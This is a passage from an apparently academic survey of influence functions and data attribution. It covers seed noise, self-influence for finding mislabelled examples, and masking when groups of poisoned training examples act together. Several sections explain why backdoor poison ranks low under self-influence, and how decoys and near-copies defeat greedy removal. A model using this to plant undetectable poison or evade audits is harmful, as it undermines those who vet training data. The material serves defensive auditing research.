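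Noise puts a ceiling on any correlation. Suppose that the true effects of different examples on a query have variance $v$, and that the seed adds noise of variance $s^2$ to each measurement. If the auditor averages over $K$ seeds, even perfect scores would have an expected correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v + s^2/K}}.$$

If the noise is three times as large as the spread of the true effects ($s^2 = 9v$), a perfect method gets a correlation of 0.32 with one seed, 0.73 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. A published correlation of 0.3 from a single seed could therefore mean a bad score or a bad test. Step 4 of the procedure lets us tell which, because retraining with nothing removed gives an estimate of $s$.

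Removing more examples at a time takes less compute than adding seeds. If the effects of individual examples are additive and uncorrelated, removing 100 random examples at a time makes the variance of the true effects 100 times as large, so a single seed gives the same ceiling of 0.96. This is the main practical argument for the LDS, and Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups on ImageNet for the same reason. However, testing groups relies more heavily on linearity and additivity.

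In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training on a data set as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example shifts that distribution slightly. On this view, a score should predict the shift rather than the outcome of one draw. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" and report that common methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well.

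They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. The derivative along the training path converges to the classical influence formula, apart from a component in the flat directions, if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, the run settles into a local minimum, and certain other conditions hold. The loss doesn't have to be convex. In a small regression on the strength of concrete, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. An auditor with several trained models could shift each by its own influence estimate to get an approximate sample of the models she would have had without the example.

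Nguyen and colleagues averaged over all their models for the digits and found that no scoring method's average scores correlated with the average effects of removal. The scores agreed much better with the effect of a small local change, one extra training step on the example. Ten seeds may have been too few. If the noise is ten times the spread of the effects, the correlation with ten seeds can't be expected to exceed 0.30. But noise isn't needed to explain the result, which also fits Bae and colleagues' finding that the scores measure something other than the effect of retraining. Both explanations probably apply to large networks, but nobody has trained one with enough seeds to separate them.

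Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting scores only for pairs whose effect stands out from the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. A successful poisoned example should belong to such a pair, since an attacker wants an effect that survives whatever seed the victim uses. An attack that works in only one run out of five is harder to detect, because the other four dilute its average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that averages can miss important examples. In their artificial regression, removing one point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

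### Fixing the randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by changing the question. For a prediction $\hat f$ of a model's output $f$, averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce only the first part. The second part is the same for every method because it comes from the seed, not the data. If the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice stay fixed, the second part is zero, and a method can in principle be exactly right.

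MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, comes close to matching the results of retraining. The table gives its average LDS when the retrained models use the same random choices as the original.

| Model | Test | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | |
| ResNet-9, photographs | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | |
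| GPT-2-type model, fine-tuned on stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

In the test by Ilyas and Engstrom, existing methods reached about 0.25 on the photographs and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Chen and colleagues used 300 retrained models and averaged over ten seeds for the photographs and four for the stories. Their figures for the photographs fall as more data is removed, which shows that the linear approximation becomes less accurate. The story model, which started from an existing checkpoint and trained on only 2,048 passages, shows no such decline when 5% of the data is removed.

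These results show that a derivative can predict the effect of removing a small random share of a deep, non-convex network's training data, so non-convexity alone doesn't make influence scores useless. Much of the older methods' failure must come from how they approximate the derivative.

The tests don't show what would happen with another seed. They remove an example by setting its weight to zero, so every other example stays in the same batch. An auditor who deletes documents from a corpus and retrains will usually change the batches too, which amounts to using a new seed. The rankings may not carry over to the new run, since those of Lee and colleagues barely agreed between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact scores over many seeds would predict the average behaviour of retrained models, but each seed requires a separate training run and a separate backward pass for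 every query.

The right version depends on the auditor's purpose. To investigate why a deployed model gave a harmful answer, she needs to know about that particular model, so fixing the randomness is right. To decide what to delete before the next training run, she needs effects that hold across seeds.

### What a good correlation promises

Finding poison requires only that the poisoned examples rank near the top. The order of the millions of examples below them is irrelevant. Correlations weigh the examples differently. Chen and colleagues prove that if effects add up exactly, the Pearson correlation over random subsets equals the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true scores over the whole training set.

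Suppose that 50 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned. Each poisoned example has a true score of 10 on the query, and the clean examples have true scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One scoring method gives every clean example its true score but gives every poisoned example a zero. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, yet none of the poisoned examples are in its top 50. A second method gives the poisoned examples their true scores and the clean ones random scores with the same scatter. The correlation is then only 0.09, but the top 50 are all poisoned.

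The reason is that a random 1% of this training set contains 0.5 poisoned examples on average, so the test hardly ever removes more than two or three of them together and never shows how the model behaves without the backdoor. Averaging over queries can also hide a failure. Chen and colleagues used two methods to approximate the scores for 500 queries from 100 backward passes. The first had an overall error of 16% and an average LDS of 0.34, while the second had an overall error of 78% but a higher average LDS of 0.45. The overall error depends mostly on queries with large scores, whereas the average LDS counts all queries equally. An auditor investigating one bad output should check the result for that output.

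Leave-one-out tests on the top-scoring examples are closer to what an auditor needs, and their results are somewhat more encouraging. On the small digit network with weight decay, Basu and colleagues found that influence scores agreed well with retraining for the 100 highest-scoring training images and poorly for images around the 30th percentile. An auditor can accept that. But a test that picks its examples by their scores can only reveal false alarms, because it never includes a poisoned document with a score near zero. It therefore bears on precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, but not on recall, the share of poisoned examples that get flagged.

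Estimating recall requires some examples known to be poisoned. An auditor can plant a few dozen in a copy of the corpus, train once, check that the attack worked, and count how many reach the top of the list ranked by influence score. This takes one training run instead of hundreds, but the count applies only to attacks that resemble the planted one.

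## Finding mislabelled examples when no fault has been seen

An auditor who hasn't seen the model do anything wrong has no query to trace. She can still compute the self-influence of every training example, which estimates how much the model's performance on that example depends on having trained on it. She then sorts the examples from highest to lowest and reads from the top. The model can learn an ordinary label from many similar examples, but it can usually learn a wrong label only from the example that carries it, so mislabelled examples should rank higher.

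The accuracy of such a score depends on the six assumptions. Using it to search for bad examples requires a seventh assumption, that the rest of the data doesn't support those examples.

### From Cook's distance to self-influence

In least squares, self-influence is the squared residual times the leverage, $R_i^2h_i$. Cook's distance contains the same product:

$$D_i = \frac{R_i^2\,h_i}{p\,s^2\,(1-h_i)^2}.$$

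The number of weights $p$ and the error variance $s^2$ are the same for every observation, so self-influence is nearly proportional to Cook's distance when leverage is small and $(1-h_i)^2$ is close to 1. This no longer holds when leverage is large, as Cook's four invented observations show.

| Leverage $h$ | Squared residual $R^2$ | Cook's distance times $p$ | Self-influence $R^2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
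| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 20.25 | 9 | 5.06 |

All four observations have the same Cook's distance, but self-influence ranks them in the same order as their training loss. The error from the linear approximation is again largest where leverage is highest. Deleting the observation with a leverage of 0.90 would raise its own loss by 4.95, which is 55 times its self-influence. Deleting the one with a leverage of 0.25 would raise its loss by 7.88, compared with a self-influence of 5.06.

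In logistic regression, if the model gives probability $p_z$ to the label of example $z$, self-influence is

$$S(z,z) = (1-p_z)^2\;\cdot\;\tfrac1n\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The second factor is analogous to leverage. Training loss, $-\log p_z$, depends only on $p_z$, so sorting examples by loss does not account for leverage.

Sorting by loss has a precedent in several early outlier tests, which picked the observation with the largest absolute residual, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). That observation is the most likely outlier if the errors are normal and the outlier's mean has shifted. Cook and Weisberg proved that it may not be the most likely one if the outlier has a larger variance instead of a shifted mean.

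### Spam and photographs

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter, a logistic regression on the words of 4,147 emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained the filter, and simulated a person checking emails in order and correcting each wrong label. Across 40 runs with different labels flipped, checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than sorting by training loss or checking at random. A likely reason is that a model with a weight for every word can partly fit a wrong label through the email's rarer words. That lowers the email's loss, but its high leverage raises its self-influence.

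Pruthi and colleagues set a harder test for TracIn. They trained a classifier on correct data, then changed the labels of 10% of the training examples to the incorrect label to which this classifier assigned the highest probability, and trained again. On the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, the corruption lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They compared TracIn with influence functions and with representer points, a method that writes each prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. All three methods used only the network's last layer.

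The top 20% of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for the other two methods. The auditor would check 10,000 photographs to find between 4,000 and 5,000 wrong labels, so at least half of the photographs she checked would be correctly labelled. TracIn also did best on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where following every training step found the errors only slightly faster than using checkpoints.

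Memorisation probably explains the gap on photographs. The final network agreed with 99.6% of the labels in the corrupted training set, so it must have learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones. That leaves little gradient for a score from the final model to measure. TracIn started from the 30th of 270 passes through the data, when the network may not yet have learned many of the wrong labels.

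Other image tests fit this explanation. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports that finding 80% of the wrong labels in a subset of CIFAR-10 with influence functions meant checking 75% of the images, which is hardly better than checking them in random order. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) compared TracIn with a score that needs no trained network, on data with 20% label noise. TracIn did better than that score on photographs in 100 classes and worse on pictures of clothing. The suggested cause is that the network had already memorised some of the easier clothing errors by epoch 20, where TracIn's checkpoints began. Following Pruthi and colleagues' advice to skip the very start of training can therefore make TracIn miss errors in easy data.

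Influence functions sometimes find nearly as many mislabelled examples as other methods. On digits with 20% of the labels wrong, *f-INE* reports that its own method, which accounts for randomness in training, found about as many errors as TracIn and only about 4% more than influence functions.

### What the gradients add to the training loss

TracIn's success on photographs needed less machinery than its formula suggests. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the last layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the prediction error (the predicted probabilities $\hat y$ minus the label $y$, written as a vector of zeros and a one) and the layer's inputs $a$. TracIn self-influence is therefore

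$$\sum_i \eta_i\,\lVert \hat y_i - y\rVert^2\,\lVert a_i\rVert^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the checkpoints. Apart from the size of $a$, this adds up how wrong the model was about the example at several points in training. Computing it takes no backward pass. The learning rates hardly matter either, since Pruthi and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally. They didn't include training loss in the comparison, so nobody can tell from their test whether adding up the loss over the same checkpoints would have done just as well.

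In other settings, loss has worked nearly as well as influence scores. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) covers models that add up many small decision trees, trained on 22 tabular data sets with 40% of the training labels corrupted. A version of TracIn for trees ranked slightly above plain loss, but the two found similar numbers of wrong labels. The TracIn version also used separate validation data to measure each example's effect, but this extra information improved the results very little.

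George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, compared ten detectors, including self-influence, TracIn and training loss, on 19 text and tabular data sets. They trained about three million linear and boosted-tree models and found no clear winner, because the lead of the detector that did best was small compared with the variation between data sets. That detector checks whether an example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient of other examples.

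Koh and Liang's spam test is the main evidence here that leverage helps, and it used a model for which the classical assumptions hold. An auditor with a large network could reasonably start with the training loss at a few early checkpoints, since that takes only one forward pass per example at each checkpoint. Self-influence is worth computing as a second ranking, mainly to find mislabelled examples that have high leverage and a low loss.

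### Rare examples with correct labels

Leverage also causes false positives. For example, an ordinary email might have a wrong label, to which the filter gives a probability of 0.1, and a leverage factor of 0.002. An email in a language that few other emails use might have a correct label, to which the filter gives a probability of 0.6, and a leverage factor of 0.02.

| | Training loss | $(1-p_z)^2$ | Leverage factor | Self-influence |
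|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email, wrong label | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| Rare email, correct label | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0032 |

The rare email scores twice as high as the mislabelled one, although ranking by loss would have put the two in the right order. Both emails get little support from the rest of the data, and the auditor can't tell from a single number whether that is because an email is rare or because its label is wrong.

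In practice, the examples with the highest self-influence are not all mislabelled. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows photographs sampled from the top tenth of ImageNet by self-influence. Some have wrong labels, while others are ambiguous or have cluttered backgrounds with several objects. In the bottom tenth, the labelled object usually fills most of the picture. In language-model training, *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found high average self-influence both for text with jumbled words and for clean text from an unfamiliar domain.

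Discarding every top-ranked example can therefore do harm. George and colleagues point out that rare examples carry most of the information about under-represented groups. In their tests, filtering usually left the classes less balanced than before, because the detectors flagged minority classes more often. Filtering each class separately keeps a small class from being removed entirely, but it made no consistent difference to the resulting models.

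Measuring leverage without the label can tell the cases apart. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) scores a training example by adding its loss, adjusted for training on it, to the average self-influence the input would have if its label came from the model's own predictions. The rare email would have a high value on this second, label-free term and a modest loss, while the mislabelled ordinary email would have a low label-free term and a high loss. Ng and colleagues use the sum, but an auditor could look at the terms separately and have someone first read the examples with a high loss and a low label-free term. Ng and colleagues also soften the model's probabilities before computing the influence, because an overconfident network assigns too little probability to unlikely labels.

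With a set of trusted examples, the direction of a gradient becomes useful as well as its size. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods that score each training example against a trusted reference set and flag those with the most negative scores, because a wrong label tends to push the model away from the right answers. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for training images that raised the loss on misclassified test images. Flipped labels stood out clearly among digits but less so among chest X-rays, where many correctly labelled images also seemed harmful.

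### Seeds, layers and the size of the model

Ordinary influence scores often change when a model is retrained with a different random seed. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested whether self-influence does too. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long inputs, to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries paired with encyclopedia text. They compared its ranking of training examples by self-influence with a second model's. The second model differed in batch size, data order and starting parameters in one comparison, and only in size or type of attention in the others. Two lists of the top 10% would share 10% of their members by chance.

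| What changed | Layers scored | Shared members of the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and batch size | Last two | 88% | 0.93 |
| Seeds and batch size | First two | 78% | 0.78 |
| Model size, 220 to 770 million parameters | Last two | 42% | 0.43 |
| Model size, 220 to 770 million parameters | First two | 68% | 0.63 |
| Type of attention | Last two | 42% | 0.29 |
| Type of attention | First two | 61% | 0.59 |

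These scores evidently vary less between runs than scores between different examples, for which an earlier study found rank correlations below 0.07. An example that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. But the ranking depends on the architecture as well as the data. Scores from the last layers were the most consistent between seeds but the least consistent between architectures, so an auditor who scores a corpus with a small model can't assume that the large one would flag the same examples.

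On a much noisier corpus of translation sentence pairs collected from the web, the top lists from two runs shared only 41 to 65% of their members. Even a ranking that is stable across runs may be poor at finding errors.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Bejan and colleagues gave new, wrong labels to a random 10% of the Natural Questions examples and looked for them in the self-influence ranking. The top 20% of the ranking contained 29% of them, not much more than the 20% expected from a random order, but the top 30% contained 94%. About 65% of the mislabelled examples therefore ranked in the band between, below many examples whose labels had not been changed. An auditor who stopped after the top 20% would conclude that the method had failed, although checking the next 10% would have uncovered most of the wrong labels.

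She has no easy way to know how far down the ranking to read. George and colleagues chose the cut-off that produced the best model on validation data. This worked when the validation labels were clean. When they contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, the procedure usually removed nothing, because validation doesn't detect errors that both sets share. Another method they describe is to mislabel some examples on purpose and see where they rank, but this assumes that the real errors behave like the invented ones.

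Real label errors may not rank near the top. Bejan and colleagues checked the ranking of 205 randomly chosen examples from Natural Questions that human experts had already judged. None of the wrongly labelled examples were in the top 20%, and most were in the lower and middle parts. The sample is small, with probably no more than about 30 wrong labels, but a random ranking would be expected to put a fifth of them in the top 20%. Tests of this kind on text are scarce. *f-INE*, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* and *Integrated Influence* (2025) all planted their label errors in images.

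George and colleagues found a similar difference between artificial and realistic noise. They corrupted the same data sets once by giving each example a random label with a probability of 30%, and once by labelling every example with imperfect automatic rules. Filtering worked worse on the rule-made errors, and a detector's performance on random errors did not clearly predict its performance on rule-made ones. A rule makes the same mistake on every similar example, so the model learns the mistake as it would any other pattern.

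### Why poison ranks low

*Integrated Influence* explains that self-influence finds random errors because the link between input and label in one mislabelled example differs from the link in correct examples and in other mislabelled ones. A backdoor, however, works only if the model learns a consistent pattern, so an attacker wants the poisoned examples to share the same link. George and colleagues exclude data poisoning from their study as a more complex problem.

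Suppose fifty spam emails in the training set are labelled "legitimate". If the errors are accidental and the emails have nothing in common, the filter might give each wrong label a probability of 0.1, so the factor $(1-p_z)^2$ is 0.81. If all fifty instead contain the same odd phrase, which appears nowhere else, the filter can learn to associate the phrase with "legitimate". It might then give each wrong label a probability of 0.98, and the factor drops to 0.0004, about 2,000 times smaller.

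Leverage doesn't make up for this. In least squares, when $k$ observations have identical explanatory values, each has a leverage of at most $1/k$, because they share their influence on the same fitted value. Even if the fifty emails aren't identical, the phrase they share does little to distinguish any one of them, which is an instance of masking.

Scores from early checkpoints may flag some of the fifty planted emails before the filter has learned the phrase, and all fifty would have high loss under a filter trained only on trusted email. A trusted reference set is less useful if none of its emails contain the phrase, since the planted emails may barely affect the loss on it. Clean-label poison is even harder to detect, because its labels are correct and even an uncorrupted model may fit them well. If the auditor has only the finished filter and no fault to trace, sorting by self-influence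 could put the fifty emails near the bottom of her list, among the examples the filter fits best.

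## Why examples that act together are hard to find one at a time

Deleting one of the fifty planted emails would hardly change the spam filter, but deleting all fifty would break the link between the odd phrase and "legitimate". The sum of their influence scores predicts the effect of deleting all fifty only if their individual effects add, and this additivity can fail badly even in least squares.

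### Two planted points and a straight line

A line through the origin, fitted by least squares to ten genuine points at (1, 1) and two planted points at (10, 0), has a slope equal to the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is $10/210$, or 0.048. Without one of the planted points the slope is $10/110$, or 0.091, and without both it is 1. Deleting either planted point alone makes little difference because the other keeps the line nearly flat, an effect called masking. First-order influence scores predict that deleting one planted point would raise the slope by 0.023 and deleting both would raise it by 0.045, but deleting both actually raises it by 0.952.

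The same fit also shows the reverse effect, swamping, in which outliers make good observations look bad. The line passes closer to the planted points, whose residuals are −0.48, than to the genuine points, whose residuals are all 0.95. An auditor who sorted the points by training loss, highest first, would therefore read all ten genuine points before any planted one. If she deleted them as she went, the slope would fall further, to 0.024 after five deletions.

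Deep learning has nothing to do with this failure, which occurs here in a convex least-squares fit.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact effect of deleting a group $U$ from a least-squares fit. In Cook's notation it is

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-U)} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X_U^\top\,(I-M)^{-1}R_U, \qquad M = X_U (X^\top X)^{-1} X_U^\top,$$

where $X_U$ and $R_U$ hold the explanatory values and residuals of the group. The diagonal of $M$ contains the leverages of the group's members. The other entries, the cross-leverages, measure how much changing one member's response would move the fitted value of another. The usual shortcuts all simplify $(I-M)^{-1}$.

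| Method | What replaces $(I-M)^{-1}$ | Predicted change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| First-order scores, added up | $I$ | 0.045 |
| Exact single deletions, added up | The inverse with only the diagonal of $M$ kept | 0.087 |
| Second-order approximation | $I + M$ | 0.089 |
| Exact group deletion | Nothing | 0.952 |

Even perfect knowledge of every single deletion gives less than a tenth of the true change. The shortcuts fail because the planted pair contributes 200 of the 210 in the sum of squares, so almost nothing else determines the slope. For $c$ identical copies of an observation with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues show that deleting all of them has

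$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Here $c$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.476, so the ratio is 22. It has no upper limit as $ch$ approaches 1. They call this amplification.

Cancellation occurs when deleting two observations changes the prediction less than deleting only one of them. Deleting either one from the full data moves the prediction in the desired direction, but once the more influential one is gone, deleting the other moves the prediction back. A list of the highest individual scores can therefore include examples that should stay in the data.

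### Dropping a few rows from a study

In the line example, the scores still rank the planted points above the genuine ones, and only the predicted size of the effect is wrong. Economists have tested how well such a ranking finds the small set of rows that changes a result most.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) examines a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to credit on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so the study found no significant effect. One household had an influence score of 4.95, which implies that deleting it would raise the estimate to 0.40. Refitting without that household gave 0.4. Deleting 15 households produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

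First-order scores worked well here because no household had much leverage. In a comparison of two groups, an observation's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. If each group had about 8,000 households, 15 households in the same group had a combined leverage of about 0.002, compared with 0.952 for the two planted points. The households were influential because of their extreme profits.

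*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) estimates that testing the deletion of every set of 16 rows from 16,500 would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per fit. The paper compares seven faster methods on six linear regressions, three on artificial data and three on real data. In each regression, deleting at most 1% of the rows could reverse the sign of a coefficient. A method failed if deleting the rows it chose and refitting did not reverse the sign.

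| Method | Tests failed, out of 6 | Time for 75,000 rows and 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores, added up | 5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact single deletions, added up | 4 | 0.05 seconds |
| Influence scores, refitting after each deletion | 1 | 63 seconds |
| Exact single deletions, refitting after each deletion | 0 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox (optimisation) | 1 | 1 hour |
| FH-Gurobi (optimisation) | 5 | 4 minutes |
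| FH-Gurobi with a better starting point | 2 | Over an hour with only 10 variables |

One artificial data set had 1,000 points scattered around a line with a slope of −1 and a single outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which pulled the fitted slope to almost +1. An ordinary point ranked first for deletion by influence score, because the fitted line ran almost exactly through the outlier and left it with hardly any residual. Refitting could not help, because only one deletion was needed and the wrong point ranked first. Computing the exact effect of deleting each point on its own identified the outlier.

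Another data set had 1,000 ordinary points and ten in a distant cluster, which changed the fitted slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Both additive methods picked some points from the cluster and some ordinary ones, so they showed both masking and swamping. Both refitting methods picked exactly the ten cluster points. In a data set of gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells, refitting found 172 cells whose deletion reversed an association, while the additive methods failed to reverse it even when allowed to delete 656.

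Huang and colleagues chose the real data sets to show failures, and they also report cases in which every method succeeded, so the table does not estimate how often additive scores fail in practice. If the auditor deletes the rows on a list and the result changes, she has shown that those rows matter, but if the result stays the same, deleting a different list of rows might still change it.

### Why refitting works and what it would cost

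Greedy removal with refitting deletes the most influential observation, fits the model again, recomputes every score, and repeats. Huang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch, who proposed removing outliers step by step to deal with masking.

In the example with two planted points, deleting either one raises the slope by only 0.043. After the model is refitted without that point, the other planted point's leverage is 0.909 instead of 0.476, and deleting it raises the slope by 0.909. Refitting works because it measures each deletion against the remaining data, so a deleted point can no longer mask the effect of another planted point.

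Hu and colleagues prove that the greedy method still fails when the most influential single observation does not belong to the most influential group. Adding a decoy at (3, −2) to the twelve points, for example, makes the slope 0.018. Deleting the decoy raises the slope by 0.029, while deleting a planted point raises it by only 0.015, so the greedy method deletes the decoy first. An auditor who may delete only two points ends with a slope of 0.091, although deleting both planted points would have given 0.211. A third deletion brings the slope to 1. One decoy therefore forces only one extra deletion, but an attacker could plant many. Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which refitting with exact single deletions failed. They did construct adversarial data on which greedy methods failed, and an auditor looking for poison has to expect an adversary.

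For a neural network, the main obstacle is computation. The version that passed every test needs the exact effect of each single deletion. Least squares has a formula for this, but a network with 50,000 training examples would need about 2.5 million training runs to make 50 deletions. Using influence scores reduces this to one new training run per deletion. Because the scores depend on the random seed, Hu and colleagues averaged them over five models, which would bring the total to 250 runs. They tried this on a small two-layer digit classifier, with some shortcuts to save time. For every group size they tested, recomputing the scores as they deleted examples found a more influential group than ranking the examples once.

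A large group of near copies is harder for the greedy method. If there were fifty planted points at (10, 0) instead of two, the slope would start at 0.002, and the first deletion would raise it by only 0.00004. After 49 deletions it would still be only 0.091, and the fiftieth would raise it to 1. A change of 0.00004 is detectable in least squares because the fit has no noise. In a network, the difference between two runs with different seeds would probably be larger than the effect of nearly every deletion, so the auditor could not tell whether she was making progress. Deleting suspects in batches would take fewer training runs and produce larger effects, but it would also reintroduce some of the additive method's errors within each batch.

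### Groups of examples in learned models

First-order scores don't always predict group effects this badly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make these scores fail on logistic regressions for five data sets, including spam, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. In some groups the examples shared a feature value or lay close together, while in others they all had a large influence on the same query. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the scores usually understated the size of the effect, often by a lot.

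*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that in logistic regression, as in least squares, a first-order score has to be divided by about $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, to give the effect of a single deletion, so the score is always too small. If $h$ is similar for most examples, all the scores are too small by a similar factor and still rank the examples correctly. This was not the case for photographs of cats and dogs, where the scores even ranked groups of examples in the wrong order.

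Rubinstein and Hopkins propose correcting each example's score for that example's own leverage and then adding up the results. This was much more accurate on logistic regressions with many parameters, and it came closer to the true effect of deleting a single mislabelled photograph of a car. But it ignores the cross-leverages, so in the example with the line it predicts 0.087 instead of 0.952. Their proof of its accuracy assumes that different examples overlap little, an assumption that near copies of the same poisoned example violate. They do not expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

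The good rankings found by Koh and colleagues may not extend to backdoors either. They show that first-order scores understate a group's effect most when few of the remaining examples point in the same direction as the deleted ones. Deleting spam emails that share an ordinary word leaves plenty of similar emails. But if only the poisoned examples contain a trigger, deleting them leaves nothing similar, so they could be among the groups whose effect the scores understate most.

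Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, accounted for interactions between examples by adding a second-order term to the expansion of the model's parameters. On a logistic regression for digits, this raised the correlation between predicted effects and the results of retraining by more than 55% when they removed half of the training set, and by at least 15% for groups from a single class. On a network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order predictions correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

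The extra order also helps little when masking is strong. Hu and colleagues show that each further order adds one more term of the series

$$(I-M)^{-1} = I + M + M^2 + \dots$$

For the two planted points, each term contributes 0.952 times as much as the one before. It takes 15 terms to reach half of the true change.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order estimate of how the parameters move and look more closely at how the query loss responds. If $\Delta_U$ is the predicted shift in the parameters and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss, their estimate for deleting a group $U$ is

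$$\sum_{z\in U} S(z,q) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\Delta_U^\top H_q\,\Delta_U.$$

The added term is a sum over pairs of examples, where a pair contributes a positive amount if both examples push the model in similar directions and a negative amount if they push it in opposite directions. Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 image classifier, using groups of similar examples chosen to be difficult. Its rank correlation with retraining results was higher than that of first-order scores in all six, by up to 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction as well either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially.

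This is the most encouraging result for groups in neural networks, but the estimate still relies on the first-order shift in the parameters, which masking makes too small. Suppose the query is the planted output, a response of 0 at $x=10$, and its loss is half the squared error. Deleting both planted points raises that loss by 49.9, but the first-order scores predict a rise of 0.22, or 0.32 with the interaction term. The method can help an auditor compare groups, but a small predicted effect doesn't mean a group is harmless.

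All of these corrections also require a group to score, and when effects aren't additive, the auditor can't find the best group by sorting individual scores. If she suspects a particular phrase or source, she can score all the matching examples together. For such a group, Koh and colleagues found that a single Newton step, which uses the group's gradients and the Hessian of the remaining data, was usually much more accurate than adding up scores. The step is exact for least squares, but they tested it only on logistic regression, and each new group needs its own matrix inversion or an equivalent calculation.

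### Fitting the trusted data first

High-breakdown methods avoid masking by preventing outliers from shaping the fit. One such method, least median of squares, minimizes the median squared residual instead of the sum. In the example, it gives a slope of 1, which fits ten of the twelve points exactly. The planted points then have residuals of −10 instead of −0.48, which makes them easy to spot. The method can withstand contamination of nearly half the data.

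Leverage needs the same treatment, because several outliers together can distort the average and spread of the explanatory values and so look less unusual. The SAS documentation page *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* summarises Rousseeuw and van Zomeren's 1990 solution, which plots each observation's residual from a robust fit against its robust distance from the bulk of the data. Distant observations that lie close to the fitted line are good leverage points, which make the estimates more precise, while those with large residuals are bad leverage points. This distinction would help with the rare but correctly labelled email that self-influence ranked above a mislabelled one.

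Robust fits tend to flag too many observations, so a careful analyst adds the flagged ones back one at a time and checks which still look wrong. According to Huang and colleagues, Atkinson suggested a similar two-step method in 1986, using least median of squares to find potential outliers and ordinary single-observation measures to confirm them.

The closest equivalent for a corpus would be to train a reference model on data the auditor trusts, then measure its loss on every other example. The fifty planted emails would have unusually high loss, though clean-label poison might not. The model would also have high loss on good text of a kind missing from the trusted data, such as text in a rare language, so the auditor would face swamping again.

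Someone looking for poisoned examples may have no trusted data. Programs for least median of squares handle this by fitting many small random subsets of the data, some of which are likely to contain no outliers. Fitting a line takes only two observations, so even if 10% of the data are bad, 81% of random pairs are clean. A neural network needs far more data. If 0.1% of a corpus is poisoned, the chance that 50,000 random examples include no poison is about $2\times10^{-22}$.

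A random sample is more likely to contain no poison when poison is very rare. With 50 poisoned documents among a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none. An auditor could train several small models on separate samples of this size and look for documents to which most of the models assign low probability. But models trained on so little text would also assign low probability to much harmless material.

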